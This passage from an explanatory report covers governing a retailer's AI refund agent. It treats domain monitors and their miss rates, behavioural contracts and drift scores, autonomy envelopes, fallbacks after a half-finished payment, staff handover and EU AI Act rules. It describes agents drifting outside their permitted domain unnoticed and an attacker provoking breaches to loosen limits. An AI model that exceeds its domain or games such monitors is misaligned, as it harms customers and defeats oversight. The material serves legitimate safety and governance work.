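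| Steps in the task | Tasks with an unnoticed exit | Share of all steps taken outside the domain |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5% | 3% |
| 50 | 22% | 12% |
| 100 | 39% | 22% |
| 200 | 63% | 37% |

The refund agent's record allows up to 20 customer messages and 12 tool calls. If each message and each call counts as a step, the longest permitted chat has about a 15% chance of an unnoticed exit from the domain at this rate.

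The steps in a real task aren't independent, because the model reads the whole conversation before each one. If it mistakes a compensation claim for a refund request at step 3, the mistake stays in the text and influences what it does next. Some tasks are also riskier from the start, such as handling an order with several parcels and a disputed date.

Dependence of this kind can make the 22% much too high. Suppose each of the 50 steps goes wrong in 0.5% of tasks. The share of tasks affected is then only 0.5% if the same tasks go wrong at every step, and 25% if no task goes wrong twice. So as long as the rate per step is right, the 22% can be only slightly too low.

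But the rate may rise as a conversation gets longer and the original request makes up less of it. If it rose steadily from 0.5% at the first step to 1.5% at the fiftieth, about 40% of tasks would leave the domain. The retailer should measure exits on complete tasks of different lengths, because a rate measured on short chats may not apply to long ones.

### Contracts for a whole session

Some exits from the domain can be detected only from the order of events. The same call to refund €45 for the kettle is within the domain before the agent reads the courier's note and outside it afterwards. *The Accountability Horizon* (2026) describes "Policies on Paths", in which a rule takes the agent's whole sequence of actions as its input. The retailer could use this approach to write the rule "no refund once an injury appears anywhere in the chat or the documents".

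A rule for whole sequences also has to specify which endings are acceptable. In *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026), an agent's contract defines a class of acceptable outcomes, which can include declining the case or passing it to a person. Under such a contract, an agent that reads the courier's note and hands the case over has fulfilled its obligations, even though the customer has no refund yet.

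*Agent Behavioral Contracts* (Bhardwaj, 2026) gives a more formal version. A contract specifies conditions that must hold at the start, rules about the agent's state, rules about its actions, and a recovery procedure. Each rule is either *hard*, meaning a single breach breaks the contract, or *soft*, meaning the agent may break it briefly if it recovers. For the refund agent, "never pay more than €100" would be hard and "reply in the customer's language" could be soft.

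An agent satisfies the contract over a session of T steps if, whenever the starting conditions hold, both of these are true:

- With probability at least p, every hard rule holds at every step.
- With probability at least p, whenever the share of soft rules that hold falls below 1 − δ, it returns to at least 1 − δ within k steps.

Suppose there are ten soft rules, with p = 0.99, δ = 0.1 and k = 3. If the agent breaks two soft rules at step 8, it must be keeping at least nine of the ten again by step 11. It could also break one soft rule for the entire session without breaching the contract, because δ tolerates that. (Bensalem and colleagues describe δ as setting a confidence level, but in Bhardwaj's definition it is the tolerated share of broken soft rules.)

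Bhardwaj shows what recovery could add with an agent that complies at each step with probability 99%. If the steps are independent, it gets through 100 steps without a breach only 36.6% of the time. If recovery repairs 95% of breaches in time, the chance that none remains unrepaired is at least

1 − 100 × 0.01 × 0.05 = 95%

This bound adds up the chances of an unrepaired breach, so it doesn't require the steps to be independent. But part of the improvement comes from counting a repaired breach as a success. That is reasonable for a reply in the wrong language, which the agent can translate, but not for a compensation payment, which the agent can't recover by sending a better message. The retailer should therefore treat any exit from the domain that could move money as a breach of a hard rule. Recovery also can't begin until the breach is detected.

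*Governing What You Cannot Observe* (2026) also points out that if recovery means relaxing a limit after a breach, an attacker can provoke breaches to loosen it. Bhardwaj's recovery steps mostly avoid this problem, since they correct the agent's instructions, reduce its autonomy, call a person or end the session.

### The drift result and the measurements

Bhardwaj also defines a *drift score* D between 0 and 1, which combines the share of rules that the agent is breaking with the difference between its recent mix of actions and a reference mix. If the refund agent normally searches for one order per refund and starts searching for ten, the score rises even if it hasn't broken a rule. Bhardwaj models the score with the equation

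dD = (α − γD) dt + σ dW

Here α is the rate at which behaviour moves away from the contract when nothing corrects it, γ is the strength of recovery, and σ dW is random variation. The correction grows with D, so the average score settles where drift and recovery balance, at D = α/γ. With α = 0.02 and γ = 0.2, that average is 0.1, and doubling γ would halve it.

This result follows from the equation, so it holds only as far as the equation describes real agents. The paper's main condition, that γ should be greater than α, is also weak, because it only keeps the average score below 1, the highest possible score. A company would need to choose a much lower limit on the average score and estimate α and γ for its own agent.

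The experiments covered 1,980 sessions, mainly of financial advice, with models available in February 2026. GPT-4o-mini judged every reply against 12 rules. In six-turn sessions, agents with a contract broke soft rules 5.2 to 6.8 times on average, depending on the model, while agents without one broke them 0 to 0.3 times. Bhardwaj attributes the difference to contracts revealing breaches that would otherwise go unseen. However, the same evaluator also scored the sessions without a contract, so it should have found such breaches there too. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) cautions that the baseline detects almost none "by construction", because an agent without monitoring cannot report them. These two accounts of how the baseline was scored are inconsistent, so the comparison is poor evidence of how many breaches a contract uncovers.

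Agents with a contract kept 88% to 100% of the hard rules on average, but a single breach breaks the contract. Mistral Large 3, at 88%, broke hard rules 4.2 times per six-turn session. p refers to the share of sessions without any hard breach, which the averages don't give.

Another experiment is closer to leaving the domain in the middle of a task, because the user's behaviour changed at the third turn. When the user began to test the limits of what was permitted, the share of hard rules that Claude Opus 4.6 kept fell from 98.0% to 94.3%. Contradictory instructions lowered Llama 3.3's share from 100% to 93.3%, while GPT-5.2 stayed at 100% throughout.

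The evidence for the drift result is weak. The drift score never exceeded 0.27 in 12-turn sessions, but it was still rising towards the end. GPT-5.2's score was about 0.08 for the first eight turns and 0.17 by the twelfth, so the sessions were too short to show that drift levels off. Bhardwaj also ran sessions with recovery switched off, which should have increased drift if the theory was right. Each of the four models tested had the same mean score, to three decimal places, with and without recovery. This is odd for separately run sessions, and it doesn't support the claim that recovery limits drift.

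The retailer can still divide its rules into hard and soft ones and set a deadline for recovery. Checking the rules took less than 10 milliseconds per action, but this assumes that other software has already turned the conversation into values such as "injury mentioned: yes". The domain monitor has to produce these values, and it sometimes gets them wrong.

Software can guarantee limits on payments, rather than only make breaches unlikely. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) proves that a checker can ensure that a contract always holds, whatever tool calls the agent requests. A cap of €200 per account could therefore hold even after the agent has left its domain. The proof requires the engineers' model to cover every state the system can reach, including those caused by outside events. If the model includes "paid" and "failed" but not "pending review", the guarantee may fail when the payment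 service returns that unexpected status.

### Reducing the agent's freedom in stages

When the monitor notices an exit, it doesn't have to shut the agent down. Bensalem and colleagues give their care-home robot an *autonomy envelope*, written as

E(ŵ) = (L, Π, H)

where ŵ is the system's estimate of the current state of the world. From this estimate, the software sets the level of autonomy L, the permitted actions and tools Π, and the number of steps H before the next checkpoint. If conditions worsen, the envelope may only shrink. Where several limits apply to the same quantity, the tightest one counts.

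The table adapts this to the refund agent, with invented settings.

| Current state | What the agent may decide | Tools | Steps before the next check |
|---|---|---|---|
| All conditions met | Refunds up to €100 | Order search, refund, handover | 5 |
| No connection to the carrier's parcel data | Refunds up to €50 | Order search, refund, handover | 2 |
| Unclear whether the customer wants money | Which question to ask the customer | Order search, handover | 1 |
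| Injury mentioned, or payment status unknown | Nothing | None; ordinary software starts the fallback | 0 |

Longer tasks need more checks, and each check can raise a false alarm. Suppose each check has a 1% chance of wrongly stopping a task that is still inside the domain, independently of the others. Checking after each of 50 steps would interrupt 39% of such tasks, while checking after every fifth step would interrupt about 10%. But with a check every five steps, the agent takes an average of three steps outside the domain before even a perfect monitor detects the departure. A reasonable compromise is to check more often only when something already looks wrong, provided that software still checks every payment before it goes out.

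Bensalem and colleagues want the same estimate of the world always to produce the same verdict, so that an auditor can reconstruct the decision, but the estimate may still be wrong. Software can reliably detect a lost connection, but the third row of the table depends on interpreting the customer's request. If the monitor wrongly classifies the request as clear, the agent keeps its full powers. Bensalem and colleagues also report no trial of the envelope they propose.

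### A half-finished refund

*Governing What You Cannot Observe* argues that wrongly stopping an agent is a setback but reversible, because a person can review the case and let the agent continue, while wrongly letting it proceed can do irreversible harm. Preferring to stop is a good rule before the agent has acted, but it is less reliable once the agent is partway through a task.

Suppose the customer whose jacket was too small has confirmed a €64 refund. The payment service sends the money, but the order database fails before the software can record the refund. The software has received no confirmation, which would also be the case if the payment had failed. The table compares the possible responses.

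| Response | If the money went out | If it did not |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | The order looks unpaid, so the customer could get a second refund | The customer waits for money that nobody is sending |
| Undo the refund | The customer loses money she was owed | There is nothing to undo, and a new charge would take €64 from her |
| Finish by repeating the payment | She may get €128 | She gets her €64 |
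| Finish by updating the order record | The record is correct | The record shows a refund that never happened, so software rejects her next request |
| Hand over | Staff can correct the record if they can see the payment | Staff can send the refund, but she waits longer |

Stopping does harm here because the retailer's other checks rely on the order record. The software would approve a second refund for the jacket and understate the account's 30-day total by €64. Every other response also goes wrong in at least one of the two cases, so the fallback must first find out whether the money went out.

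A *minimal risk condition* for this agent is a state in which nobody can pay the refund twice, the evidence is safe and someone is responsible for the case. Ordinary software could reach it and then resolve the case as follows:

1. It blocks further refunds to the account and saves the details of the payment outside the order database.
2. It shows the customer a fixed message that the retailer is checking her refund and will reply by a stated time.
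3. It puts the case in a staff queue.
4. It asks the payment service about the original payment, using a unique reference that it attached to the call.
5. If the money went out, it updates the order record without paying again, then lifts the block.
6. If the payment failed, or no answer comes within ten minutes, a member of staff decides what to do.

After the third step, the account is in the minimal risk condition, but the refund is still unfinished. Similarly, a car on the hard shoulder is fairly safe, but someone still has to get it home. The block also prevents the customer from getting a refund for anything else in the meantime.

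Ordinary software should run this procedure instead of the language model. The conversation may already contain a promise that the money is on its way, and the model could repeat it or try the payment again. Ordinary software can follow the same six steps every time, and engineers can test it by disconnecting the database.

According to *Agent Contracts* (2026), halting an agent in the middle of a model's run would require support from the model's provider. Without that support, the retailer can still refuse the agent's next tool call, but neither method recalls a payment that has already gone out.

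Stopping can do more damage when an agent changes many things in sequence. If a coding agent stops halfway through moving a shop's customer records to a new database, the shop may be able to find only some of its customers. The shop could instead have the agent work on a copy and switch over once everything is complete. If this is impossible, the record of the domain should list the points where the agent can safely stop, and the software should check the conditions for the next stretch before the agent begins it.

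### Who takes over

The retailer might hand difficult cases to a second AI agent, which would be available at any hour. Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj tested how often two agents fail together. In 6,000 retail and financial tasks, one agent passed its work to another, and both ran Mistral's small 24-billion-parameter model. When at least one of them failed, both failed 90% of the time. When the second agent ran a different model, the figure was 74% or 79%, depending on the model.

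Some of this could be the first agent's errors spreading to the second, but agents that worked separately on the same task also tended to fail together. The model tested failed more than a third of the tasks, and stronger models would fail far fewer, but the result is still a reason to doubt that a second copy of a model will succeed where the first became confused.

A person who is formally responsible for taking over may not be ready to do so. The driver in the 2016 Tesla crash in Florida was supposed to watch the road but was not paying attention. However, the car never asked the driver to take over, so the crash is evidence about attention rather than about how well people respond to a request. The retailer's staff also have minutes rather than seconds to take over, although they start without having followed the conversation.

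There is little direct evidence about handovers from software agents to people. Bhardwaj's recovery procedure can end with a call to a person, and the fallback in Bensalem et al. includes human takeover, but neither paper measures what the person then does. *Agent Contracts* leaves to future work the rules on when a person must approve an action.

The earlier risk calculation included a scenario in which staff mishandled 1% of the requests they took over. The share may well be higher for requests they take over in the middle of a task, because they must work out what the agent has already done and promised.

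The retailer can measure this with staged cases that have a known right answer. Half of the staff could receive only the agent's summary, and the other half also the customer's own words, the log of tool calls and the condition that no longer held. The agent's summary may repeat the misunderstanding that caused the exit, but staff can check the log to see whether the software received a payment confirmation. If staff handled 300 independent, realistic cases without harm, the rule of three would put their harm rate below 1% with 95% confidence.

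Staged cases that arrive one at a time would not test an outage, when many agents' tasks fail at once. If a database failure sent 200 chats to ten members of staff and each case took six minutes, the last customer would wait about two hours. If the failure happened at 19:00, half of the cases would still be open when the staff went home at 20:00, and those accounts would have to stay blocked overnight.

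## Approving, widening and withdrawing an agent's domain

The retailer now has estimates of how often the refund agent does harm inside its domain, how many out-of-domain requests reach it and how well staff handle the cases it passes on. A manager still has to decide whether these estimates justify letting the agent pay customers on its own. The record of that decision should be precise enough for colleagues to tell later whether the decision still holds.

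### An acceptance statement for the refund agent

The statement below assumes the strict setting of the domain monitor, which misses 5% of out-of-domain requests. All its figures are invented.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| System | Refund agent 1.4: the model version, instructions, tools, payment checks and monitor threshold in the test report |
| Domain | Domain record, version 3 |
| Risk bound | At most 0.8% of all requests end in harm |
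| Undetected out-of-domain requests | At most 0.5% of all requests |
| Owners | The head of customer service runs the agent; the head of risk accepts the remaining risk |
| Expiry | Six months after signature |
| Events that end the approval early | A change to the system without the agreed retests; ten or more undetected out-of-domain requests in a monthly sample of 2,000; a month without that sample; a payment above the limits; disclosure of a customer's data to someone else; disputed refunds above 15% of in-domain requests (the tests assumed 10%) |

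The risk bound has three parts. Of every 100,000 requests, the strict setting leaves 81,600 in-domain requests with the agent and sends 18,200 to staff. If the agent does harm in at most 0.1% of those in-domain requests, it adds at most 0.082% of all requests to the bound. If staff mishandle at most 1% of theirs, they add at most 0.182%. Nobody knows what happens in the undetected out-of-domain requests, so the head of risk counts them all as harmful and adds the full 0.5%. The total is 0.764%.

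Each part is estimated from a sample at 95% confidence, so the confidence in the total is at least 85%. A head of risk who wanted 95% confidence in the total would need about 98.3% for each part, which would raise the number of clean in-domain tests from 3,000 to about 4,100.

Suppose that during a pilot, staff read 2,000 randomly chosen requests and found four that were out of domain and undetected. That is 0.2%, and the true share is below about 0.46% with 95% confidence, so the agent meets the 0.5% limit.

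The threshold for ending the approval has to allow for chance. If staff had to prove again from every monthly sample that the share was below 0.5%, five undetected requests would be enough to end the approval, and an unchanged agent would lose it in about 37% of months. With a threshold of ten, an unchanged agent would lose approval in fewer than 1% of months, while a rise in the true share to 0.8% would end the approval in the first month about 96% of the time. If the true share were exactly 0.5%, the count would stay below ten in nearly half of all months, so staff should also add up the results over longer periods.

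An approval based only on a benchmark pass mark is short, but it omits important information. Suppose an agent scores 92% on a customer service benchmark with a pass mark of 90%. The benchmark's makers chose the requests and their mix, and the score doesn't show what happened in the other 8%. It also gives no reason to withdraw the agent when its instructions or customers change. The World Economic Forum considers standard model benchmarks insufficient for agents because they often miss risks such as tool misuse. A single score can also average out large differences between abilities. Bensalem and colleagues cite a benchmark that tested sixteen agents, with scores of 68.4% for content safety and 30.4% for behavioural safety.

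A department eager to get its agent approved cannot tailor a benchmark's questions, which is one advantage benchmarks have over the retailer's own tests. The retailer could use a benchmark to choose which models to test further.

### The playbook's gates

The World Economic Forum's playbook divides the life of an agent into three phases, each with a gate. A team that doesn't meet a gate's conditions goes back to the earlier steps.

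1. *Design.* The owner of the deployment and an "accountable risk owner" approve the agent's limits, the planned controls and the evidence required for release. The retailer therefore has to choose its 0.1% and 0.5% before it sees any results, which makes it harder to adjust the limits to fit them.
2. *Release.* The controls work in the live system, and nobody can bypass them in normal operation. The agent has met the required thresholds in a *sandbox*, a copy of the real environment in which it cannot do anything irreversible. Staff have practised stepping in, and the company can pause the agent and revoke its access without delay.
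3. *Continued operation.* The company can reconstruct each serious action from its logs, records every significant change and holds its reviews on schedule. This gate has no end date, because the company has to keep meeting the conditions.

The second signature matters because the head of customer service benefits from the savings. The Forum also asks companies to decide in advance what happens when the people responsible for operations and for risk disagree. At the retailer, the safest rule is that the agent makes no payments until someone senior to both decides.

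To give an agent more authority, a company has to pass what the Forum calls *promotion gates*. It specifies beforehand what evidence of safety and usefulness would justify the increase, such as a comparison with human performance. The agent must also have been stable in live use, and the owners have to sign again. The playbook gives no figures, so each company must decide how much evidence is enough. If the retailer wanted to raise the agent's refund limit from €100 to €150 per item, six months of smaller refunds without problems would be weak evidence, because expensive coats may attract more determined fraudsters. The retailer would need to test the agent on refunds above €100, and perhaps have staff approve those refunds for a period.

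Between scheduled reviews, the owners must renew the authorisation if the agent's scope, context, tools, authority or risk classification changes, if its behaviour drifts, or after an incident. Someone will usually notice a new tool, but drift is harder to act on unless the company has defined it with a number, like the ten requests in 2,000. The Forum also warns of "silent scope creep" and wants companies to list in advance the changes that would put an agent outside its intended use.

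### What to retest after a change

Repeating every test after every change would be slow, and people might skip the tests. EU product rules offer a sensible limit. A substantially modified product needs a new assessment, but the manufacturer need not repeat tests on aspects that the modification doesn't affect (Schnurr, 2026, *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*). The table applies this rule to the refund agent.

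| Change | Results that still hold | What the retailer must check again |
|---|---|---|
| The vendor updates the model | Payment limits and other exact checks, which run in ordinary software | The harm rate, the agent's handling of out-of-domain requests, and the monitor if it uses the same model |
| The agent gets a tool for exchanging items | Exact checks on the old tools, if their code is unchanged | Old requests, because the agent may now pick the wrong tool, and combinations of tools |
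| Business customers may use the agent | Results for private customers | The harm rate, miss rate and false alarm rate for business customers |
| The mix of requests shifts | The harm rate for each kind of request | The overall harm rate, the share of undetected requests and the workload of staff |

Giving an agent a fourth tool raises the number of ordered pairs of tool calls from 9 to 16, so even a small addition can require many new tests.

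A model update may leave the written domain unchanged, but the existing test results show only how the old configuration behaved under the conditions the domain describes. The Forum therefore wants evidence tied to a specific configuration. If the engineers try the updated model on 300 independent in-domain requests and none causes harm, the upper bound on its harm rate is 1%, ten times the figure in the acceptance statement. The 3,000 clean tests of the old version don't lower that bound unless the engineers have reason to think that the two versions fail on the same requests. An updated model can be better on average and still mishandle a request that the old one got right.

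Improving one part of a system can also harm another. In an example from Schnurr, a hospital uses one AI system to score patients' risk before surgery, and a second uses that score to decide how readily to raise an alarm on the ward. The first system's vendor recalibrates it on more recent patients, which makes it more accurate for elderly people. The ward system now receives scores unlike those it was tested on, so its alarms may become less reliable even though nobody has changed it.

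The refund agent's monitor could fail in the same way. The retailer chose the monitor's threshold using scores from the old model. If the new model gives out-of-domain messages slightly lower scores, the miss rate at that threshold might rise from 5% to 15%. With 4% of requests out of domain, the monitor would then miss 0.6% of all requests, which is above the accepted limit.

The retailer should therefore keep the old version running until it has tested the new one. If the vendor withdraws the old version before then, staff can approve payments in the meantime. The Forum points out that many of a company's agents may share one model, in which case a single flaw can affect all of them at once.

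Schnurr also describes plans in which a provider declares certain changes in advance so that they don't require a full reassessment. For example, the retailer could agree that a change in opening hours needs only the fixed regression suite. It should keep the list of such changes short, because even a small change to a model's instructions can have unexpected effects.

Some changes affect the risk without changing the agent or its domain. Exponent (2026), an engineering consultancy, notes that a car's operational design domain covers where and in what conditions it operates, but not how the company runs the service, such as what remote assistants do. It recommends recording this in a *concept of operations*, so that operational changes also prompt a review of the safety case. Exponent sells help with such documents, but a domain record can indeed miss these changes. If the retailer cut the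 staff who take over chats from ten to five, the record would stay the same, but in an outage affecting 200 chats, the last customer would wait about four hours instead of two.

### Widening the domain

The retailer can use its logs to find requests that might be worth adding to the agent's domain. Suppose the monitor correctly stopped 3,800 out-of-domain requests last month. Staff label a random 1,000 of them and find that 300 were requests to exchange an item for another size. That suggests about 1,140 such requests a month, and staff already know how to handle them.

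This is evidence of demand. It doesn't show that the agent would handle exchanges safely, because the monitor sent all these requests to staff.

The log of missed requests provides a little evidence about safety. Suppose 20 of them came from customers who wanted another size, and each time the agent refunded the item and correctly explained how to order the replacement. Twenty cases without harm cannot rule out a harm rate of almost 14%. The monitor also mistook all 20 for ordinary refunds, so they may not be typical of exchanges.

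The retailer could use the logs to write the new line and realistic tests for it. The agent could then propose exchanges for staff to carry out, and the owners could sign a new version of the statement once the results met their limits. Demand alone is a poor reason to widen the domain, because a common request, such as an address change, may still be too risky for the agent.

If customers regularly get the agent to do something outside its record and the monitor misses it, someone will suggest adding it to the record because it happens anyway. If the retailer always agreed, the domain would eventually become "whatever customers ask for", and the share of undetected out-of-domain requests would fall from 0.2% to zero. But if there had been 200 such requests a month and 10% had ended in harm, the agent would still harm 20 customers a month. Those cases would now count as in-domain, although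 the 3,000 in-domain tests included nothing like them.

To prevent this, the retailer should add requests to the domain only after testing them, and should judge past results against the version that applied at the time.

### Withdrawing the agent

An approval does little to limit risk if the company cannot practically withdraw it. The refund agent handles about 82% of requests, so stopping it would raise the staff's workload from 18,200 to 100,000 requests a month. A manager might therefore be tempted to overlook the tenth undetected request in a sample.

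The retailer can reduce the temptation by preparing a smaller domain to fall back to, such as refunds of up to €50, but it needs enough evidence for that domain too. If only 1,000 of the 3,000 clean tests were of refunds up to €50, the upper bound on the harm rate for those refunds is 0.3%, not 0.1%. If the agent disclosed personal data, a lower payment limit would not help, and the retailer would have to stop the agent altogether.

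When a company retires an agent completely, the World Economic Forum wants it to disable the agent's tools, remove its credentials, close any automated routes to it and assign its work to someone else. Otherwise, a forgotten scheduled task could still use the refund agent's access to the payment service after the agent is gone from the website.

### Intended purpose in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, which regulates AI systems according to their risk, has a legal concept similar to the operational design domain, called the *intended purpose*. Article 3 of the Act defines it as the use for which the provider intends the system, including "the specific context and conditions of use". The *provider* develops the system, or has it developed, and offers it or puts it into service under its own name, while the *deployer* uses it. The July 2026 amendments left the definition of intended purpose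 unchanged.

The provider's instructions, technical documentation and sales materials all help determine the intended purpose. An advertisement can therefore widen that purpose even if no engineer has tested the new use.

The purpose helps determine whether a system is "high-risk" and has to meet the Act's strictest requirements. High-risk systems include those for certain uses in areas such as education and employment, as well as some AI in regulated products. Giving shoppers small refunds is probably not a high-risk use, but the retailer's agent still has to comply with the transparency rules for chatbots, which took effect in August 2026, according to *Celebrating the AI Act delay?* (Fadilpašić, 2026).

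The retailer built its agent on a rented model and uses it under its own name, so the retailer is probably the provider. Suppose another shop buys a finished refund agent from a software company, then also uses it to rank customer service staff for promotion, which is a high-risk use. Under the current text in the European Commission's *Article 25*, the shop becomes the provider of a high-risk system. It must then meet a provider's obligations, including a conformity assessment to show that the system satisfies the Act's requirements.

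The software company is no longer the provider of that system, but it has to cooperate with the shop. The July amendments specify that this includes sharing technical documentation and known failure modes, and giving access for testing. The company has no such duty if it clearly stated that customers must not turn its product into a high-risk system. The shop could then have all the obligations of a provider without the information it needs to meet them.

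These obligations do not apply yet. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, gives start dates of 2 December 2027 for the listed high-risk uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), lists late technical standards as one reason for the changes.

A provider cannot avoid the high-risk rules by describing its system vaguely, according to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). If its materials present the system as suitable for almost anything and do not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the intended purpose includes those uses. Forbidding a use in the terms of service is not enough if the advertising encourages it. The guidelines, which the Commission published for comment in May, are not binding,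 but they would give providers a reason to state a narrow purpose, whereas a broad domain can make the retailer's own figures look better.

A model update to a high-risk system can also require a new conformity assessment. This applies if the update is a *substantial modification*, meaning a change that was not foreseen in the first assessment and that affects either compliance or the intended purpose. Schnurr notes that whether a vendor's change of model qualifies depends on what was foreseen in the first assessment. Providers therefore have a reason to define that assessment broadly. This rule probably doesn't cover the refund agent, so the retailer's duty to retest it comes from the retailer's own acceptance statement.

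Schnurr considers Article 25 a poor fit for agents with broad abilities. The rule works best when someone decides to use a system for a new purpose, but an agent connected to all of a company's systems might contribute to a hiring decision without anyone planning it. A domain monitor could alert the company that this had happened, but it would not settle who was legally responsible.

### Blame, usefulness and false comfort

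A company could use a written domain as an excuse. Tesla's manual advised against using Autopilot on roads like the one near Williston, and the retailer could similarly tell a customer who had lost money that her request was outside the agent's domain. But she never saw the written domain, and the agent answered her anyway.

The acceptance statement is the best reply, because it makes these requests part of the risk that the retailer has accepted. The head of risk expected some to get through and counted them all as harmful, so the retailer can hardly blame customers for sending them. Asking a refund agent for compensation is very predictable, and the AI Act calls such cases *reasonably foreseeable misuse*, which means use outside the intended purpose that may result from predictable human behaviour. The retailer should also state in the record that a customer's rights do not depend on the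 domain. However, it can reasonably hold a fraudster responsible for lying about owning an account.

A narrow domain may also make an agent useless. The strict setting wrongly sends 14,400 in-domain requests a month to staff, which costs €57,600 at €4 each and makes those customers wait. Still, if every request would otherwise cost €4 in staff time, the agent saves about €327,000 a month before the cost of running, testing and monitoring it. The retailer can also let the agent handle doubtful cases with restricted powers, as in the autonomy envelope that Bensalem and colleagues propose, and widen the domain as evidence accumulates.

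The objection will be right for some jobs. Under the World Economic Forum's test, a job needs an agent if the company can define success without specifying every step. If the retailer narrowed the domain so far that it could specify every step, a web form with a "Refund this item" button would be cheaper and more predictable. If the only domain the retailer can support with evidence is too small to justify the expense, it should leave the work to staff.

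The most serious objection is that a written domain can give false comfort. A manager who reads "refunds up to €100 only" may relax even though nobody is checking what else the agent does. The earlier bound on the agent's risk without a monitor was about 4.1%, however carefully the retailer had written the domain.

The retailer deals with this by making monitoring a condition of the approval, so a month without a sample ends the approval. But the people who read the samples can become complacent too. The Forum warns that frequent checks may turn into routine approvals, and recommends rotating the reviewers and testing them on cases with known answers. The retailer could hide 50 known out-of-domain chats among the 2,000. If the readers recognised only 40 of them, they would probably be missing a fifth of the real ones as well, so if they found eight real ones in a month, the retailer should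 estimate that there were ten.
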